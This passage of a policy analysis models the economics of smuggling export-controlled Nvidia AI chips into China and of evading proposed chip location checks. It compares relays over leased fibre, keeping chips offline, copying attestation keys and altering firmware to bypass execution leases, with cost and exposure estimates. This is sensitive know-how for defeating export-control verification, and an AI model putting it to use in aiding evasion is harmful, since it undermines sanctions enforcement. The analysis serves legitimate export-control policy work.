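Once investigators had found a copy, the verifier could stop accepting its key. IAPS compares location checks to the registers that mobile networks use to refuse stolen phones by their identity numbers, and a chip registry could hold a similar list. The discovery would cast doubt on every other chip of the same generation, including those of honest owners, because the verifier could no longer assume that a signed reply came from the chip. BIS would probably have to inspect many sites that had passed every check, starting with those of the company that registered the copied chip.

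## What a smuggled chip is worth under each strategy

A location check hurts a covert program if it reduces the computing the program gets or raises what it pays. For a single chip, the effect of each evasion strategy fits in a short formula:

net value = *V* − *E* − *p* × *X*

*V* is the value of the computing the chip delivers over its working life, *E* is the cost of evasion per chip, *p* is the chance that someone exposes the diversion, and *X* is the loss the program would suffer from exposure. It could lose the chips, a supplier who would have sold it more, or helpers who go to prison. The purchase price is the same under every strategy, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

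Market prices give a fair idea of *V* and part of *E*. There seems to be no published estimate of *p*, though figures on smuggled volumes help in guessing it.

### Prices and rents in China

The best price evidence is for Nvidia's B300, an eight-chip server that US rules bar from sale in China. In April 2026 four industry sources told Reuters that the server cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China and about $550,000 in the United States, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. That is about $125,000 per chip in China and $68,750 in the United States, a premium of about $56,000.

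The premium had been much smaller a few months earlier. In late 2025 the same server cost about 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000) in China and about $500,000 in the United States. The difference, about 14% or $9,000 a chip, had to cover freight, middlemen and the risk of prosecution.

The sources linked the jump to the crackdown that followed the Super Micro indictment in March. They also described strong demand from Chinese technology companies and uncertainty over exports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, so enforcement explains only part of the jump. The higher premium makes chips more expensive for a covert program, but it also increases profits for smugglers who can still deliver them.

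Some buyers turned to older hardware. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were repurposing gaming cards. Nvidia's monitoring service doesn't offer attestation for the A100, and the Chip Security Act exempts gaming cards, so location checks might miss much of this hardware.

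*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by late November sellers in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price. That would put the premium at around $350,000 a chip. A week earlier, a new Commerce Department rule had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes sellers offering thousands of B300s that they had intended for data centres serving Chinese customers. Rental prices at data centres elsewhere in Asia dipped. The rule seems to have lowered the value of B300s outside China and raised it inside, widening the gap that smugglers profit from.

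The $3.4 million figure is an asking price, and it may be too high given April rents. That month, the rent for a B300 server in China reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, about $27,000, or $3,400 a chip. At that rent, the owner would earn back the April price of $1 million in 37 months, but earning back $3.4 million would take more than ten years, and the chips would be obsolete long before then. Chinese rents may have risen since April, or the sellers may expect buyers to bargain. The April figures are safer for the calculations below because the Chinese price, the US price and the rent all date from the same time.

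### How many chips get through

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI is particularly unsure how much smuggling goes undetected, and how many of the chips that investigators list as diverted or missing reached China.

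The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, according to Quartz. Its evidence included 132 online listings that together implied about 100,000 H100s (CNAS, 2025). That total may be too high, because sellers can advertise chips they don't have and several sellers can advertise the same ones.

The Financial Times estimated that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, according to PC Gamer. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months, which works out to about $37,500 a chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 27,000 chips, or 107,000 over a full year at the same rate, which is close to the number implied by the online listings.

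Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes interviews that journalists at The Information held in 2024 with members of eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence that it had completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million, so together they had sold at least $800 million worth.

Epoch AI's median estimate puts smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's AI computing power. This is compatible with Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But smuggled chips could matter much more to China, where they would make up most of the AI computing power at the top of Epoch AI's range.

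#### A rough chance of exposure

The volumes also give a rough value for *p* without location checks. At $37,500 a chip, the servers in the Super Micro case ($510 million) and the California case ($300 million) come to about 22,000 chips, or 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate. If everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro went to China, the share would be about 11%. This calculation mixes chips with H100-equivalents and ignores smaller cases, so it shows only that the chance of exposure was probably low.

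### What a relay costs

IAPS estimates that leasing one strand of dark fibre costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. Its estimate for a relay from Gdańsk to Kaliningrad is $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which implies about 78 miles (125 km) of cable. IAPS calls these "gross estimates" and adds that many states that might use a relay already have some fibre, which could carry this traffic at almost no extra cost.

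Since one line can serve any number of chips, the cost per chip depends mainly on how many chips share it. The table also applies the same price per mile to a straight line from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 1,580 miles. A real undersea route would be longer, and its price could be quite different.

| Chips sharing the line | Gdańsk to Kaliningrad, per chip a month | Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, per chip a month |
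|---|---|---|
| 100 | $78 to $1,170 | $1,580 to $23,700 |
| 1,000 | $7.80 to $117 | $158 to $2,370 |
| 10,000 | $0.78 to $11.70 | $16 to $237 |

For a program with 10,000 chips, the short line would cost at most about a third of 1% of the April rent of $3,400 a chip, and the long line at most 7%. A program of that size can therefore afford the fibre on either route, but money can't remove the 25 milliseconds that the relay adds on the long one. A smuggler with 100 chips might pay a third of the chips' rental value for the short line.

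A relay also needs people and a registered site. IAPS expects that the owner would have to run the deception constantly and fix it when it fails. If the site and staff cost $100,000 a month, which is only a guess, they would add $10 a month per chip for 10,000 chips. Over four years, the relay would then cost at most about $1,000 a chip.

### What an offline chip loses

A chip that never answers a landmark needs no fibre, and the value it loses depends on how much its owner isolates it. An operator who blocks only the landmark's messages can still rent the chip to customers. The reported B300s in China Telecom's network show that a diverted chip needn't be hidden. An operator who isolates the whole data centre gives up that rental income but can still use the chips for training and internal work.

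Offline chips also lose the manufacturer's support. The Standard quotes Nvidia as saying that it "does not provide any service or support" for diverted systems. With a relay or a copied key, the chips appear to be at a permitted site, so the front company could try to return a broken one under warranty. A front company that says its servers are still in boxes can't plausibly report that one has failed in use.

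At the replacement rate of the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, about 0.45% a year, a program with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year. Replacing them at the April price in China would cost $5.6 million a year, or $2,250 per chip in the program over four years. That is more than the relay costs, though the B300 may fail at a different rate from the older chips in the study.

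The cost of going without updates is harder to estimate. If it wasted a tenth of the chip's working time, the loss would be about $12,500 over the chip's life. Buyers do not seem to expect a much larger loss, since in April they paid almost twice the US price for servers without support.

### Tampering has a high first cost

Copying keys or altering firmware costs a lot once and perhaps little afterwards. If *F* is the cost of the first success, *N* the number of chips and *m* the cost of repeating it on each chip, then

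cost per chip = *F* / *N* + *m*

There seem to be no published figures for *F* or *m* on AI chips, so these numbers are only illustrative. If the first success costs $50 million and each further chip $1,000, a program with 10,000 chips pays $6,000 per chip, while a smuggler with 100 chips pays $501,000 per chip, four times the price of a B300 in China.

The cost per additional chip depends heavily on how many chips the process ruins. If one in ten fails, the program loses one for every nine it can use, which adds about $14,000 to the cost of each working chip at the April price. A firmware flaw could bring the cost per additional chip close to zero until the manufacturer fixed it.

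Altered firmware is worth the most when chips need an execution lease to run. If a chip reaches China with 20 days left on its lease, those days are worth about $2,200 at the April rent. The same chip without a lease requirement is worth $125,000 to a buyer in China. A lease that nobody can bypass would therefore remove nearly all of a smuggled chip's value.

### The account for a program of 10,000 chips

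Suppose a program runs 10,000 B300s in a forbidden country and wants another 10,000 later. The April price of $125,000 can stand in for *V*, since a buyer who pays that much presumably expects the chip's computing to be worth at least as much.

Exposure would cut off the front company that bought the chips, but under the Act the chips already in Shenzhen would probably keep running. If the front pays the US price and the program then has to pay the Chinese price for the second batch, the program loses about $56,250 a chip. This loss is *X* in the table, and it comes to about $560 million for the whole batch. The figure is on the high side because a front company has costs of its own.

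The chances of exposure are assumptions. A copied key defeats the location check, which leaves a roughly 10% chance that ordinary investigators find the diversion. The 50% for a short relay reflects how little anyone knows about relays on the public internet. On the low-latency 5G network that Rajaraman and colleagues simulated, four years of daily checks would almost certainly expose a short relay. The figure for the offline program is based on the assumption that BIS inspects every silent site.

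| Per chip, over four years | Short relay | Offline | Copied key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the computing (*V*) | $125,000 | $112,500 | $125,000 |
| Cost of evasion (*E*) | $1,000 | $2,250 | $6,000 |
| Chance of exposure (*p*) | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Expected cost of exposure (*p* × *X*) | $28,125 | $56,250 | $5,625 |
| Net value if the program wants a second batch | $95,875 | $54,000 | $113,375 |
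| Net value if it never buys again | $124,000 | $110,250 | $119,000 |

The location check affects a covert program mostly through its future chip purchases. If the program never buys again, the value of a smuggled chip differs by only about 11% between strategies. If it wants more chips, going offline is worth about half as much as copying keys.

The net value of a smuggled chip to the offline program depends on how BIS responds to silent chips. If nobody follows up on them, the chance of exposure falls back to about 10%, and the net value rises to about $105,000, more than for the relay. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the Act's option of periodic on-site audits accommodates isolated data centres. Those audits would also determine how much a program gains by pretending to run one.

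The advantage of copied keys depends on the invented $50 million cost of the first success. If that cost were more than about $225 million, the relay would be the better choice for a program of this size. A larger program could spend more and still do better with copied keys.

#### What could change the premium

Both *V* and *X* depend on the Chinese market price, which could fall quickly. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s are in storage awaiting permission to enter China. An H200 has the same raw processing speed as an H100 and more memory, so this stock has roughly as much processing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. If Beijing lets the chips in, some buyers will no longer need smuggled ones. The B300 is much faster, though, and would probably keep some of its premium.

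The value of a smuggled chip also depends on US policy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. Transformer also expected looser export limits to reduce demand for smuggled chips. The November 2026 rule instead tightened the limits, which increased the reward for getting chips into China.

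### Resellers and state programs

A reseller values a smuggled chip differently from a state program because it sells the chip instead of using it. In April, a reseller could buy a B300 server for $550,000 in the United States and sell it for $1 million in China, leaving $450,000 for other costs and profit. By the time a location check could begin, the reseller has been paid and may have dissolved its company.

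The reseller still loses if its customers are willing to pay less. Some need chips they can use openly. A cloud company with foreign clients, for example, wants support from the manufacturer and hardware it can show to an auditor or resell later. The Standard reported that many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear US sanctions, and that some that couldn't afford the higher prices were looking into renting. In principle, a check that reveals smuggled chips should make such customers more nervous and lower the price they'll pay.

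So far, scarcity has affected prices more than this fear has. Prices rose in the months after the Super Micro indictment, and in November one Shenzhen vendor said he was also selling Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians. If buyers can ignore a landmark check by blocking its messages, it would probably lower the price only slightly.

Resellers also have cheaper ways to evade today's controls. Allen cites a December 2024 investigation which found that when smugglers were notified of an inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. This costs almost nothing and has to work only on the day of the visit. A relay would have to run for years after the sale, and a reseller would have no reason to keep paying for it unless the same supplier expected regular location checks before sending the next shipment.

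A covert program has no outside customers to reassure, so it can use chips that have no warranty or resale value and appear in no one's accounts, as long as they work. A state also has less to fear from prosecution than the people who buy for it. The worst consequence of exposure for the program is having to find another supplier.

### One flagged chip and the next shipment

If a chip fails a location check, its identity leads to a sales record, which identifies the distributor and the other chips in the same order. CNAS sees this as one of the main benefits of location checks, since they would show which exporters and later owners were involved.

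Large batches are more likely to produce at least one mistake. Suppose each diverted chip has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of revealing its location, for instance because an engineer connects it to the wrong network. If the chances are independent, a batch of 100 chips has a 90% chance of staying hidden for the year. That chance falls to 37% for 1,000 chips and close to zero for 10,000. One accurate location report could expose the supplier of a whole cluster, even if the other 9,999 chips never responded to a landmark.

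The report would also make it harder for the seller to claim ignorance. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for chips that distributors resell unless Nvidia or the server makers know the reseller means to divert them. Under BIS guidance, an exporter that sees warning signs in a transaction must ask questions, and avoiding the answers doesn't protect it. A seller that learned of one diverted chip would therefore have to look into the customer's next order or risk breaking the law.

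Chips are easiest to trace near the manufacturer. Only a few large distributors sell Nvidia's AI chips, but they supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think that following chips from one foreign company to another may be impractical without agreements between governments. CNAS has proposed that BIS require notice whenever an exporter ships a controlled chip abroad, and again whenever the chip moves to another country or owner. An investigator could then start from the flagged chip's last recorded owner instead of its first.

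Losing a $4.6 billion chip importer would set a program back far more than losing a small shell company. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September on the owners of an importer of that size, already under US scrutiny, and on chips reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian trading routes. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company by itself, but an arrest requires an indictment and usually another country's help with extradition.

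Suppliers may also stop selling to a whole region. Nvidia has reportedly halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Stan. A halt like this cuts off a program's front companies without anyone having to identify them, but it also cuts off every honest buyer there. Good location data would let Nvidia and BIS limit the consequences to the companies whose chips had moved.

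### The strategies compared

In the table, "measured" means a figure comes from records of real chips. "Estimated" covers price quotes, simulations and calculations from published figures, and "assumed" marks illustrative values. Only the replacement rate is measured. All costs are for a program with 10,000 chips, and the effects on value are for a program that wants to buy chips again.

| Strategy | Requirement | Cost per chip | Trace left | Effect on value |
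|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long relay, Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen | A registered site, a private line and at least 25 ms of timing slack (estimated) | $16 to $237 a month for fibre (assumed, from IAPS's price per mile) | At least 25 ms on every reply (estimated), and no chips at the registered site | Full value until a nearby landmark sets a tight limit, then loss of the supplier (estimated) |
| Short relay, Gdańsk to Kaliningrad | A registered site near the border and about 1 ms of slack (estimated) | $0.78 to $11.70 a month for fibre (estimated), plus $10 for site and staff (assumed) | About 1 ms on every reply (estimated), and many chips registered in one small area | About a quarter lost at a 50% chance of exposure (assumed) |
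| Staying offline | A local network and staff on site | About $47 a month for replacements, from a 0.45% yearly failure rate (measured) and the April price (estimated) | No replies, which stand out if most honest chips answer (estimated) | More than half lost if BIS inspects silent sites, about a sixth if it doesn't (assumed) |
| Copying keys | Specialists, a laboratory and chips to practise on | $6,000 once, of which $5,000 is a share of the first success (assumed) | Little in the timing, but two devices with one identity | About a tenth lost (assumed) |
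| Altering firmware to run without a lease | A flaw that the manufacturer hasn't fixed | $5,000 or more once (assumed) | A chip that computes after its lease has lapsed, visible only to someone who can examine it | Raises the value from about $2,200 to nearly that of an ordinary smuggled chip (estimated) |
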